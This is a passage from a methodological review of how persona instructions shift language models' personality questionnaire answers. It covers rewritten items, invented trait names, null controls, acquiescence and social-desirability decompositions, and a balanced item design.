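### What the rewriting can't show about instructions

None of these models was told to portray a trait, so the result shows that obvious wording contributes to consistent answers, but not that instructed shifts depend on the same cues. η² can fall even if an instruction would still change the answers in the same way. For example, a model might give scattered answers to the rewritten extraversion items without an instruction, then raise all of them by a point when told to be extraverted.

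The rewriting may also have changed what some items measure. "Remains calm in tense situations" became "was the one giving directions when the fire alarm went off", which suggests leadership as much as calm, and leadership is closer to extraversion than to low neuroticism. "Does things efficiently" became "clears in one afternoon what takes others most of a week", which could describe ability instead of conscientiousness. One of the new signs of being relaxed is sleeping soundly before an exam, which a chatbot never does. A model that answers as itself might reject that item and many others about bodies, jobs and friends, whatever traits they measure.

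Specific behaviours are also less reliable signs of a trait in people. Someone may be talkative but dislike long conversations, or value art but live far from any exhibition. Human answers to the rewritten items might therefore be less consistent too, but Song and colleagues report no human data on them, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from the models losing their cues and how much from weaker items.

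Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, gives a reason not to rely on an encoder alone to decide whether a reworded item still measures the same trait. Brooks had two language models generate Big Five items and kept 32,000 of them for study. In one condition, the generator received definitions and typical behaviours, and a filter rejected any item that used the name of the trait or of one of its attributes, such as "curious" for openness. Five encoder configurations then judged the items. One encoder could rate an item a good match for its trait while another rated the same item a poorer match. When Brooks used these judgements to assemble questionnaires of 40 main items, the versions from different encoders shared a median of only six items. Brooks also cites earlier research showing that a change of setting or role can alter what an item represents even when its topic stays the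 same. Researchers therefore need expert judgement and answers from people before they can claim that only the wording has changed.

### Giving the rewritten items to an instructed model

The natural next experiment is to measure shifts on both versions of every item. Suppose the prompt "You are talkative" shifts the model's answer to "is talkative" by 1.5 points. If its answer to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say" doesn't move, the model is probably responding to the repeated word. If that answer moves by 1.4 points, matching by shared words can't be the main cause.

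That result would still be consistent with matching by meaning, since the rewritten item is still about talking. Testing that explanation requires an instruction that neither version of the item resembles, such as "You love being noticed". A clear shift in answers to the rewritten item under this instruction would count against matching by meaning. The absence of a shift would again be hard to interpret, because the instruction and the item concern different facets of the trait.

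A smaller shift on rewritten items has at least three possible causes: the model matched the wording, it didn't recognise the trait, or the item no longer measured the trait well. To check recognition, the researcher can ask the model in a separate conversation which trait each item measures, then repeat the analysis with only the items it identified correctly. If the shifts are still much smaller on these items, the result counts against construct-level induction, because the model could recognise the trait but didn't apply it. To rule out weak items, the researcher can have people answer both versions and keep only the rewritten items that correlate with the total trait score as strongly as the originals do.

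New items also rule out the explanation that models have memorised the scoring keys, but only temporarily, because Song and colleagues have published all 84 rewritten items and later models may train on them.

### Rewriting the instruction

If the researcher rewrites the instruction instead of the items, the items keep their baselines, keys and desirability, so any difference in answers between two versions has to come from the instruction. The table shows four invented versions for extraversion to compare with "You are talkative".

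| Version | Instruction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "You rarely stop speaking." | The words "talk" and "talkative" |
| Examples | "Yesterday you chatted with the bus driver and rang three friends." | Any general description |
| Invented name | "People high in DAX chat with bus drivers and ring friends every day. You are high in DAX." | Any familiar name for the trait |
| Arbitrary code | "You belong to group ZIV, a label with no meaning." | All information about the trait |

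A paraphrase mainly tests matching by shared words. If "You rarely stop speaking" shifts answers to the items as much as "You are talkative" does, the effect doesn't depend on shared words. Matching by meaning could also produce equal shifts, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. A much smaller shift from the paraphrase counts against construct-level induction, as long as people agree that the two sentences describe the same trait to the same degree.

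Examples and invented names are more demanding tests. Someone who chats with a bus driver doesn't necessarily enjoy attention, so a model that only matches the prompt to the items should not change its answer to "Don't mind being the center of attention". If the examples shift that answer nearly as far as the word "extraverted" does, that is strong evidence that the model has induced the trait. If they shift only the answers to items about talking, that counts against its having induced the broad trait. An invented name also prevents the model from relying on what it has read about a familiar trait word. It has to infer what the people in the examples have in common and apply that to the person it portrays.

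The arbitrary code shows how much a label alone changes the model's answers. Ideally it has no effect, so the researcher can attribute the other changes to the information in the instruction.

### An invented trait called DAX-7

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, used all these kinds of instruction except examples without a name. They studied a user's attitude to risk, and their models chose between options instead of rating personality items. They tested five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters on 18 items about risk, the target trait, and 94 items about everyday style, such as a choice between plain beige wallpaper and black velvet damask.

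The plain instruction was "The user is risk-seeking." The paraphrase described someone comfortable with uncertainty who accepts the chance of a worse outcome for a larger possible gain. For the invented name, the prompt contained a short "study manual" listing past choices by "DAX-7-high" users, such as variable outcomes over stable ones, followed by an instruction to simulate such a user. A scoped version replaced these examples with a description of DAX-7 as a pattern that applies only to choices involving uncertainty, variance, possible losses or upside potential, and has no known implication for style. The arbitrary code, ZIV-4, was a label for a dataset subgroup, with no behavioural meaning.

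The table gives the mean change in the log-odds of the answer, compared with a prompt with no information about the user. Positive values mean a move towards the riskier option on the risk items and the more striking option on the style items.

| Instruction | Risk items | Style items |
|---|---|---|
| Trait name | 15.48 | 9.06 |
| Paraphrase | 15.71 | 8.17 |
| Invented name with examples | 17.50 | 9.13 |
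| Invented name with scope only | 9.38 | 1.32 |
| Arbitrary code | 1.64 | 1.59 |

The paraphrase and the invented name worked at least as well as the trait name. The models evidently chose the riskier option without the word "risk-seeking", which counts against the simplest version of matching, in which they respond to the trait word itself. The small differences between these three conditions mean little, because a change of 15 in log-odds multiplies the odds by more than three million. Most answers were therefore probably near certainty, and a further change of 2 would barely change their probabilities.

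Models could still have matched the risk items to the examples by meaning. The examples of DAX-7 included a preference for investments with higher variance, so a model choosing between two investments could have followed that example. Ren and colleagues checked that the examples didn't overlap with the 94 style items, where the invented name was just as effective as the trait name. Models therefore couldn't have copied an example when answering the style items. But taste isn't part of a risk attitude, so the change in those answers suggests that models were using learned associations that extend beyond the trait.

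The scoped version is the most interesting for the risk items. Its definition specified the kind of decision to which DAX-7 applies but did not state or logically imply that DAX-7-high users prefer the riskier option. The models still moved a long way towards risk. They may have inferred a liking for risk from "high" and "upside potential". They may also simply have responded to similar meaning, since "uncertain outcomes" and "variance" resemble the wording of risky options more than that of safe ones. Testing a "DAX-7-low" version with an otherwise identical definition would help to distinguish these explanations. The shift should reverse if the models are inferring a preference, but stay about the same if they are responding to similarity to the words in the definition.

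### Why the arbitrary code isn't a null control

A null control should leave the answers unchanged, but the bare label ZIV-4 moved the risk items by 1.64, which multiplies the odds by about five. That is small beside 15.48, but a researcher who compared the other instructions only with an empty prompt would wrongly attribute the label's effect to the trait. Subtracting it leaves 14.07 for the paraphrase, so the conclusion doesn't change here, though it might with a weak instruction.

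ZIV-4 is also a poor match for the real instructions because it gave the models almost nothing to act on, which is why Ren and colleagues describe it as a low-activation control. It can't show what an equally strong instruction about something else would do. A better comparison for a risk instruction would be an invented trait whose examples concern, for instance, punctuality, and which clearly changes answers about punctuality. If that instruction didn't change answers to the risk items, the researcher would know that the shift under the risk instruction requires the right trait, not just a vivid description.

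In a follow-up with three models from commercial developers (GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), Ren and colleagues defined the so-called arbitrary code by an unrelated rule, a preference for options that come earlier in the list and have shorter names. They had decided beforehand to count a shift of less than 0.10, on a scale from −2 to 2, as no effect. The code moved the answers by −0.80, towards the plainer options, nearly as far as the invented risk trait moved them in the other direction (+0.89). They conclude that the code isn't a null control. A rule of this kind is unsuitable as a neutral comparison because it can change a model's answer to any item.

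A researcher could apply the same design to personality items, one facet at a time. For instance, the examples of DAX might all concern talking, and the researcher would test whether answers to items about attention, energy and cheerfulness also change. Randomising the invented name, as Ren and colleagues did in the follow-up with DAX, KORL and VEEN, prevents the sound of one name from influencing the result.

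### How much rewording changes by itself

Comparing one trait name with one paraphrase isn't enough, because any change of wording can alter a model's answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured such changes in answers for 57 personal attributes, including age, values and psychological traits. They presented a situation with two possible answers, A and B, and changed one attribute of the persona at a time. They measured the attribute's effect as the change in the log-odds of A over B.

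They compared these effects before and after a model's later training, and calculated a multiplier, or gain, for each attribute on each type of question. If an attribute moved the base model's answer by 0.5 and the trained model's by 1.0, its gain would be 2. Then they changed the prompt and tested whether the old gains still predicted the effects. They changed only the wording in one condition, including the perspective from which the model answered, and only the examples in another. The examples appear to be the four worked questions and answers before each test question, so changing them isn't the same as describing a trait through examples of behaviour.

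The table shows how much better newly fitted gains predicted the effects than old gains rescaled by a single common factor. One point is 1 per cent of the total squared size of the effects.

| Model pair | Wording changed | Examples changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 3.63 | 0.84 |
| OLMo-3 | 3.91 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.57 | 0.94 |
| Tülu | 3.32 | 0.87 |

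New gains were significantly better than the old ones in all six pairs after a change of wording, but only in OLMo-3 after a change of examples. Zhou and colleagues also compared prompts within the trained models alone, and again found that the old gains did worse after rewording in all six. The differences are modest, but they go beyond changes in overall strength, which the old gains could already adjust for. Rewording changed which attributes had relatively strong effects. The gains in different prompts correlated at .97 to .99 before the average gain was removed, but at only .15 to .63 afterwards.

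These results concern the prediction of two-option answers, and Zhou and colleagues changed both the persona description and the template around it. The results don't show that models match instructions to items, because rewording could also change how clearly a model recognises each attribute or how it understands the question. In a study of personality shifts, a difference in results between a trait name and one paraphrase could therefore come from the particular sentences chosen.

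When Zhou and colleagues placed a single trait statement in a long, detailed profile, base models showed only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect that the statement had alone. Effects that small were sensitive to the numerical precision of the calculation. A narrow instruction should therefore be tested on its own, at least at first.

Using several sentences of each kind makes the comparison more reliable. Suppose sentences that name the trait move the remote items by 1.1 points and sentences that give examples move them by 0.7, while sentences of the same kind differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one sentence of each kind, chance could easily produce the difference of 0.4. With eight of each, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the researcher can conclude that the trait name has a larger effect. Instruction matching would still have to account for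 the 0.7-point shift that the examples produced in items they neither restate nor imply.

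## Separating trait change from agreement, desirability and item direction

The tests described so far give misleading results if a researcher mishandles reverse-keyed items. After the instruction "You talk a lot", for example, word overlap predicts more agreement with "Don't talk a lot", while implication and trait recognition both predict less. Confusing the direction of an item's wording with the effect under test is a polarity confound, and it can hide a real effect or create a false one.

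Reverse-keyed items are also the best way to detect acquiescence, the general tendency to agree. They help much less with social desirability because, for most traits, a model giving flattering answers agrees more with forward-keyed items and less with reverse-keyed ones, just as it would if the trait had changed.

### Raw shifts, keyed shifts and signed similarity

The earlier eight-item example avoided the problem by using only forward-keyed items. In that example, Model C raised every extraversion item by 1.2 points, regardless of its similarity to the instruction. If we added two reverse-keyed extraversion items, "Don't talk a lot" with a similarity of .7 and "Have little to say" with .6, Model C would lower its rating of both by 1.2 points, as an extravert would. The correlation between similarity and raw shift would then be only .08, because two items that resemble the instruction moved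 down. Keyed shifts count those two falls as gains in extraversion, so the same answers would give a correlation of .81.

A researcher might conclude from the first figure that similarity plays no part, or claim from the second that there is strong evidence for matching. Comparing Model C with two models that do match shows what each correlation can reveal. These two models change each answer by twice the item's similarity to the instruction. The word matcher always raises the answer, so it raises "Don't talk a lot" by 1.4 points. The meaning matcher lowers its answers to the two items that contradict the instruction. The last column of the table uses signed similarity, which is −.7 and −.6 for those two items.

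| Model | Raw shift, unsigned similarity | Keyed shift, unsigned similarity | Raw shift, signed similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matcher | 1.00 | .10 | .10 |
| Meaning matcher | .10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model C | .08 | .81 | .93 |

Raw shifts with unsigned similarity provide a test for matching by shared words, and only the word matcher scores high on it. Keyed shifts with unsigned similarity show whether the items closest to the instruction move furthest towards the trait. Raw shifts with signed similarity show whether each item moves in the direction the instruction implies, so they are the right test for matching by meaning or implication.

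Keyed shifts can mislead on items that measure other traits. The instruction "You take no interest in other people" nearly restates the item "Am not really interested in others", which is reverse-keyed for agreeableness. A model that follows the instruction will raise its rating of that item, but the keyed shift will be negative.

None of the three correlations distinguishes the meaning matcher from Model C. The regression does, but only if similarity has the correct sign. With signed similarity, the meaning matcher gets β = 2 for similarity and γ = 0 for trait membership. With unsigned similarity, it gets β = 0.09 and γ = 1.17, almost the same as Model C's 0 and 1.2. A researcher who left out the sign would report that a model that only matches meanings had recognised the trait.

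The within-construct contrast has to use keyed shifts because the near and remote items under "You talk a lot" have different proportions of positively and negatively keyed items. If a model moves all ten items one point towards extraversion, the mean raw shift is −0.2 for the near items and +0.2 for the remote ones. The raw contrast (near minus remote) is then −0.4, even though both groups moved equally towards extraversion.

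### Finding the sign of an item

Embeddings indicate the sign poorly, as the figures from *semanticfa* showed earlier. The table lists those figures beside Yanitski and Westbury's figures for same-keyed pairs.

| Pair of items | Number of pairs | Mean similarity | Mean correlation in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same keying | 115 | .71 | .39 |
| Same trait, opposite keying | 110 | .58 | −.34 |
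| Different traits | 1,000 | .57 | .02 |

The encoder does separate opposite-keyed items from same-keyed ones, but it gave no pair a negative similarity.

Yanitski and Westbury tried to correct for item direction by multiplying the embeddings of reverse-keyed items by −1, then compared the results with correlations between reverse-scored answers. Agreement fell from .43 to .14. The sign change makes the similarity between every forward-keyed and reverse-keyed item negative, even when the two items are unrelated. For example, an unrelated pair with a similarity of .57 ends up at −.57, as if the items flatly contradicted each other. A researcher who assigns signs by hand should therefore subtract the baseline similarity of unrelated items first.

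Natural language inference models handle opposites better than embeddings do. "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" have an embedding similarity of .63, but the inference model that Yanitski and Westbury used scored the pair at −1.00, a near-certain contradiction. That score is too extreme under the strict definition of implication, since someone could be the life of a party by dancing, without talking much. Human judges who apply the definition are safer for the few dozen items in a typical study.

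Another approach is to change the text that goes into the encoder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales*, reword reverse-keyed items into positive form before encoding, so that negation doesn't distort the similarities. In a shift study, the researcher could encode "Talk a lot" while the model under test still rates "Don't talk a lot", then add the minus sign. This works for simple negations, but "Keep in the background" has no obvious positive form, and any rewording may change what the item is about.

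Negation can also make unrelated items look alike. When Yanitski and Westbury grouped the 50 items by similarity, one group contained ten reverse-keyed items from four traits, including "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". An instruction such as "You don't like parties" might therefore appear similar to negatively worded items of any trait, so "You avoid parties", which has no negation, is a better choice.

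### Dividing a shift into trait and agreement

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence has an effect of around 10 per cent in human surveys. One explanation is that people are reluctant to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire. Little earlier work had tested language models for the same tendency, and one study, by Tjuatja and colleagues, used only 176 questions. The paper also warns against negative yes/no questions, because a "yes" to "Don't you talk a lot?" could mean either that the respondent talks a lot or that they don't. Rating scales with labels such as "very accurate" are less ambiguous.

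To measure agreement in an instructed model, let F be the mean raw shift of the target trait's forward-keyed items and R the mean raw shift of its reverse-keyed items. A change in the trait moves the two groups in opposite directions, while a change in agreement moves them in the same direction:

F = trait part + agreement part

R = −trait part + agreement part

Solving these equations gives

trait part = (F − R) / 2

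agreement part = (F + R) / 2

Suppose ratings on forward-keyed items rise by 1.0 point and ratings on reverse-keyed items fall by 0.4. The trait part, which is the shift towards the trait, is (1.0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7 points. The agreement part, which raises ratings on all items regardless of direction, is (1.0 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 points.

On a balanced scale such as IPIP extraversion, the agreement part cancels and the trait score rises by 0.7. On the neuroticism scale, eight of the ten items are forward-keyed, so agreement doesn't fully cancel. The same F and R would raise the neuroticism score by 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. A rise in agreement of 0.3 with no change in the trait would raise it by 0.18.

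The calculation assumes that forward- and reverse-keyed items are equally sensitive to the trait. If they aren't, the agreement part can be spurious. Suppose the instruction would raise every forward-keyed item by one point and lower every reverse-keyed item by one point, but the reverse-keyed items start at 1.4 and can fall by only 0.4 before reaching the bottom of the scale. F is again 1.0 and R is −0.4, although the model has no tendency to agree. The calculation gives a trait change of 0.7 when the true change is one point.

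Instructing the model to express the opposite pole of the trait can help tell the two cases apart. The table assumes that answers to reverse-keyed items shift only 40 per cent as much as answers to forward-keyed ones, in both directions. This could happen if the model partly misreads the reverse-keyed items.

| Cause | F, high pole | R, high pole | Agreement part | F, low pole | R, low pole | Agreement part |
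|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agreement | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Less sensitive reverse-keyed items | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

A general rise in agreement has the same sign under both instructions, while unequal sensitivity makes the sign change. The test can still fail if the persona is agreeable or contrary. A model portraying an accommodating person might agree with every item, and one portraying a hostile person might reject every item, so a real shift in agreement would also change sign. Items for other traits provide a further check, because a general tendency to agree should raise agreement with both the forward-keyed and the reverse-keyed ones.

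Negation is one possible reason for unequal sensitivity, and a researcher can examine it separately from reverse keying. "Don't mind being the center of attention" is negated but forward-keyed, while "Keep in the background" is reverse-keyed but not negated. If answers change too little only on the negated items, the model probably has trouble with "don't" rather than with the low end of the trait.

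### Response bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to differences between models. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, each item in a new conversation, and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. Of the models, 46 were open, with between one and 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. No prompt contained a persona. Their model of a rating is

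rating = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is the respondent's tendency to give high or low ratings whatever the item says. With a midpoint of 3, a respondent with θ = 4 and b = 0.5 averages 4.5 on forward-keyed items and 2.5 on reverse-keyed ones. Adding half the difference between these averages to the midpoint gives the trait level, 4. Subtracting the midpoint from half their sum gives the bias, 0.5. If a researcher makes both estimates with and without an instruction, the change in θ is the trait part above and the change in b is the agreement part.

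Meyer and colleagues then correlated respondents' average ratings of forward-keyed items with their average ratings of reverse-keyed items, before any reverse scoring. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who rate one set of items high rate the other low, and positive if they differ mainly in response bias.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without five models that gave one answer throughout |
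|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 | +.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 | +.57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 | +.74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 | +.55 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 | +.59 |

The correlation ρ also gives the share of the systematic variation between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, bias accounted for (1 − .82) / 2 = 9 per cent of the variation between people and (1 + .68) / 2 = 84 per cent of the variation between models. Across the five traits, the share was 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models.

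Misreading negations doesn't explain the bias. Reverse-keyed items often contain negations, which language models handle unreliably, so Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis without the negated reverse-keyed items. The correlations changed by between −.03 and +.08.

Some models leaned towards low ratings and others towards high ones, so simple acquiescence doesn't explain the bias either. Its cause is unclear. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the trend wasn't significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their bias was about the same as the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice the human median for openness and extraversion.

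This kind of bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 personality and risk measures, the larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistently the models answered (r = −.95, compared with −.41 in people). The average correlation between items was .61 on measures with few or no reverse-keyed items and about zero on balanced ones. High internal consistency on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items is therefore poor evidence that a model has a trait, whether or not the model was given an instruction.

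### Differences between models and shifts within one model

Meyer and colleagues' figures of 81 to 90 per cent come from comparing different models in their default state, so they do not show how much of an instructed shift is response bias. An instructed shift is the difference between two scores from the same model. Subtracting one score from the other removes any constant bias, so only a change in bias contributes to the agreement part of the shift.

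Bias's share of the variation between models also depends on how much the models differ in the trait. Suppose the standard deviation across models is 0.2 for the trait and 0.4 for bias. Bias then accounts for .16 / (.04 + .16) = 80 per cent of the variation, mostly because the models have similar trait levels. An instruction could still raise the trait by 1.5 points in each model and change the bias by only 0.1, so that most of the change in scores would come from the trait. Models seem to differ little by default. In the study by Zierahn and colleagues, differences between 244 models made up only 3 per cent of the total variation in scores.

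A constant bias can still distort a shift by pushing some ratings towards the end of the scale. For example, a model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 rates both kinds of item 4 on average. An instruction that raises the trait by 1.5 should raise its forward-keyed ratings to 5.5, but the scale ends at 5. Its reverse-keyed ratings fall to 2.5 as expected. F is 1.0 and R is −1.5, so the trait part is 1.25 instead of 1.5, and agreement appears to fall by 0.25. The study by Meyer and colleagues is therefore a good reason to report F and R for every model, but its results don't predict their values.

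### Desirability looks like a trait

The forward-reverse decomposition does not separate social desirability from trait change. A model whose answers favour whatever sounds good agrees with "Make friends easily" and rejects "Avoid contacts with others". F is then positive and R is negative, so the whole change is assigned to the trait part. Meyer and colleagues note that their own analysis also counts desirability as a difference in traits rather than as response bias.

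Training may be one reason models start high on flattering items. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the results suggested that training had moved Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits.

Items that measure the same trait differ in how flattering they are. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each of 100 IPIP statements would be in an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). The next table gives these ratings for six extraversion items. The last two columns show invented shifts for two models. One moves every item one point towards extraversion, and the other moves each item 0.4 points for every point its desirability lies above or below neutral (5).

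| Item | Key | Desirability | Shift from trait alone | Shift from desirability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make friends easily | + | 8.07 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | + | 6.65 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Am the life of the party | + | 6.47 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Don't talk a lot | − | 4.98 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Keep in the background | − | 4.70 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Avoid contacts with others | − | 2.17 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

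The two explanations make the same predictions for "Make friends easily" and "Avoid contacts with others" but different ones for the neutral items. "Keep in the background" is especially useful under the instruction "You talk a lot". A clear fall in its rating can't come from general agreement, which would raise it, and desirability predicts almost no change. Matching doesn't predict a fall because the item doesn't restate the instruction or share its distinctive words.

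Some traits have no such items. In the questionnaire that Okada and colleagues built from these statements, the forward-keyed agreeableness items have a mean desirability of 8.3 and the reverse-keyed ones 2.1, compared with 7.7 and 3.2 for extraversion. Desirability and keying are so closely tied in agreeableness that a regression can hardly separate them, just as it can't separate similarity from trait membership under the prompt "You are extraverted".

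The desirability ratings are probably good enough for this purpose. The two models' average ratings correlated at .99, and each correlated at .95 with human ratings of 100 trait adjectives. However, Okada and colleagues didn't check the questionnaire statements against human ratings, and desirability varies between cultures and situations. For example, being talkative may be an advantage in a salesperson but a fault in a librarian.

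### Measuring desirability by asking for it

Okada and colleagues measured desirability by telling models to fake their answers. They wrote 50 personas with known levels of all five traits, using the adjective lists of Serapio-García and colleagues, and gave them to nine models, three each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each persona answered the questionnaire under an instruction to be as honest as possible and under another to make a really good impression.

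For each trait, the size of the effect was

d = mean change across personas / standard deviation of the changes

with the sign flipped for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means a more flattering profile. If the personas' extraversion estimates rose by 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, d would be 1.5. A small change that is nearly the same for every persona can also give a large d, so the measure shows how consistent the faking is as well as how strong.

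When the models rated statements one at a time, asking for a good impression shifted scores on all five traits in the flattering direction in every model. The effects were comparable to those in studies that ask people to fake. Even a persona description that specifies every trait therefore doesn't prevent desirability from biasing the answers.

This contrast measures how much more favourably a model can describe itself when asked to. It doesn't show how much an ordinary trait instruction inflates the answers, and the "honest" answers may already be somewhat inflated. The request for a good impression would still be a useful control in a shift study. If "You are extraverted" and "Make a good impression" move the same items by similar amounts, including items for other traits, the extraversion result is probably due to desirability. If only the extraversion instruction moves neutral items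 such as "Keep in the background", desirability can't be the whole explanation.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Okada and colleagues also tested a format that makes it harder to give flattering answers. They paired 60 statements so that the two in each pair measured different traits but were almost equally desirable. The average gap in desirability was 0.03 points on the nine-point scale, and the largest was 0.18. For example, "Don't talk a lot" (rated 4.98) is paired with "Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists" (rated 4.90), a reverse-keyed openness item. The model indicates which statement describes it better on a scale from 1 (the left one, much better) to 7 (the right one, much better).

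When a model must choose between two equally desirable statements, a tendency to give desirable answers has little effect on its choice. A tendency to agree has no effect, because the model can't agree with both statements. A preference for the left or right side could still affect the answers, as option order does in ordinary ratings.

The scoring needs some care. If a researcher simply counts how often the model prefers each trait's statements, every point for one trait is a point lost by another, and no model can score high on everything. Okada and colleagues instead estimated how strongly each statement appeals to a persona, given its trait levels, and modelled the answer as a comparison:

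preference for the right statement = (appeal of right − appeal of left) / √2

A statement's appeal is the persona's level on the trait it measures multiplied by how closely the statement reflects that trait, with the sign flipped for reverse-keyed statements. Fitting this model to all the answers gives a separate estimate for each trait.

The paired format greatly reduced the effect of asking models to make a good impression. Many effects were close to zero, and the reduction was largest in the models that had faked most in their ratings. Some models still produced noticeably more flattering profiles despite the matching.

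A format could also reduce faking by making the answers meaningless. Okada and colleagues checked for that by correlating the estimated traits with the levels they had written into the personas. Single ratings often recovered the personas better, but the loss in the paired format was generally limited, and most of its correlations were at least .50. The trade-off between recovery and reduced faking varied between model families. Some of the loss may come from having fewer answers, since 60 statements give 60 single ratings but only 30 paired comparisons.

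Pairing statements has another drawback in a study of instructed shifts. If an extraversion instruction raises the appeal of an extraversion statement and an openness statement by the same amount, the answer to the pair doesn't change. Researchers then can't tell whether both traits moved or neither did, so pairs work best alongside single ratings.

Pairing two statements of the same trait would test wording matching more directly, although Okada and colleagues didn't do this. "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" and "Am the life of the party" have similar desirability ratings (6.65 and 6.47), but only the first is about talking. If a model told "You talk a lot" is matching wording, it should move towards the first statement. If it raises all extraversion items equally, its preference between the two shouldn't change. A model that infers only sociability might also favour the first,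 so this test wouldn't fully separate matching wording from inferring a facet of the trait.

### A balanced design

To control for all these effects, a design needs items keyed in both directions, instructions for both poles of the trait, and near and remote items matched on desirability. Four of the items already rated make a small example for the instruction "You talk a lot" and its opposite, "You keep quiet".

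| | Near | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed | Talk to a lot of different people at parties (6.65) | Am the life of the party (6.47) |
| Reverse-keyed | Don't talk a lot (4.98) | Keep in the background (4.70) |

The researcher measures F and R under each instruction, separately for near and remote items. Each group of items therefore has four mean shifts, Fₕ and Rₕ for the high-pole instruction and Fₗ and Rₗ for the low-pole one. Four possible causes produce different patterns of signs in these shifts.

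| Cause | Fₕ | Rₕ | Fₗ | Rₗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait follows the instruction | + | − | − | + |
| General agreement | + | + | + | + |
| Flattery under both instructions | + | − | + | − |
| Forward-keyed items more sensitive | + | + | − | − |

To estimate each part, the researcher adds the four shifts with the signs in its row and divides by four. The trait part, for instance, is

trait part = (Fₕ − Rₕ − Fₗ + Rₗ) / 4

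Suppose the remote items give Fₕ = 1.2, Rₕ = −0.8, Fₗ = −0.6 and Rₗ = 0.6. The trait part is (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.8. The corresponding calculations give 0.1 for agreement, 0.2 for flattery and 0.1 for unequal sensitivity. Most of the change in these items therefore follows the instructed trait.

Reversing the pole removes only flattery that stays the same under both instructions. If "You keep quiet" makes the model portray someone less likeable in every respect, its answers become less flattering as the instructed trait falls, and the difference is counted in the trait part. Near-neutral items limit this error, which is another reason to match items on desirability as well as using both poles. A ceiling can also affect the flattery part. If the answers start close to the extraverted end, they can move further towards introversion than away from it, and the estimate of flattery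 will be too low or even negative.

Four items are enough to show the arithmetic but not to support a conclusion about a model. A researcher could select perhaps five items per cell from the longer IPIP-NEO and match them on baseline rating as well as desirability. This should be feasible for extraversion, but agreeableness has few neutral items, so a shift in it will be harder to distinguish from a shift toward socially desirable answers.

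## Testing unrelated items and behaviour

The tests so far use items that measure the instructed trait, and two further tests cover other answers. The specificity test checks whether a shift stays within the trait. If "You talk a lot" also changes the answer to "Have a vivid imagination", pure instruction matching can't explain the change, because the item neither resembles the instruction nor follows from it. But the change also counts against construct-level induction of a cleanly bounded trait, in which the model adjusts only the answers that belong to the trait it has inferred.

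The transfer test checks whether the instruction also changes choices that don't look like questionnaire items, such as how much risk a model takes in a card game. Strong induction, unlike weak induction, predicts that it will. A model may still have recognised the trait even if its questionnaire answers change and its choices don't.

### Holding a second preference fixed

The main experiments by Ren and colleagues test specificity. In their experiment with invented trait names, describing a user as risk-seeking also changed the choices that models made about style. Nothing in those prompts mentioned the user's taste, so the models were free to guess that risk-seekers like vivid colours. To remove that freedom, the researchers compared three states of the second preference:

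- **Unstated:** the prompt describes only the user's attitude to risk.
- **Directional:** the prompt adds a clear preference, such as "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes."
- **Neutral:** the prompt adds that there is no preference, as in "The user has no consistent leaning in color saturation."

The model might then choose between a tangerine phone case and a pewter one with the same price and fit. For two options, the researchers' measure of sensitivity is the difference between two probabilities:

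sensitivity = |P(tangerine, risk-seeking user) − P(tangerine, risk-averse user)|

If the probabilities are .70 and .45, the sensitivity is .25. Ren and colleagues counted anything above .15 as a shift. A model that chooses tangerine 90 per cent of the time for both users has a sensitivity of zero, so a model can be neutral without splitting its choices evenly.

They tested five open models on 477 "worlds", which combined question templates with rules for how much the user values each option. Under these rules, the first attribute (attitude to risk or, in some worlds, to waiting) should never affect the second choice. They had settled the prompt format on 162 other worlds. With a directional preference, at most 3.6 per cent of the 477 worlds shifted in any model. With a neutral preference, 37.7 to 76.3 per cent shifted, depending on the model, as did 51 to 81 per cent of 160 newly written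 items.

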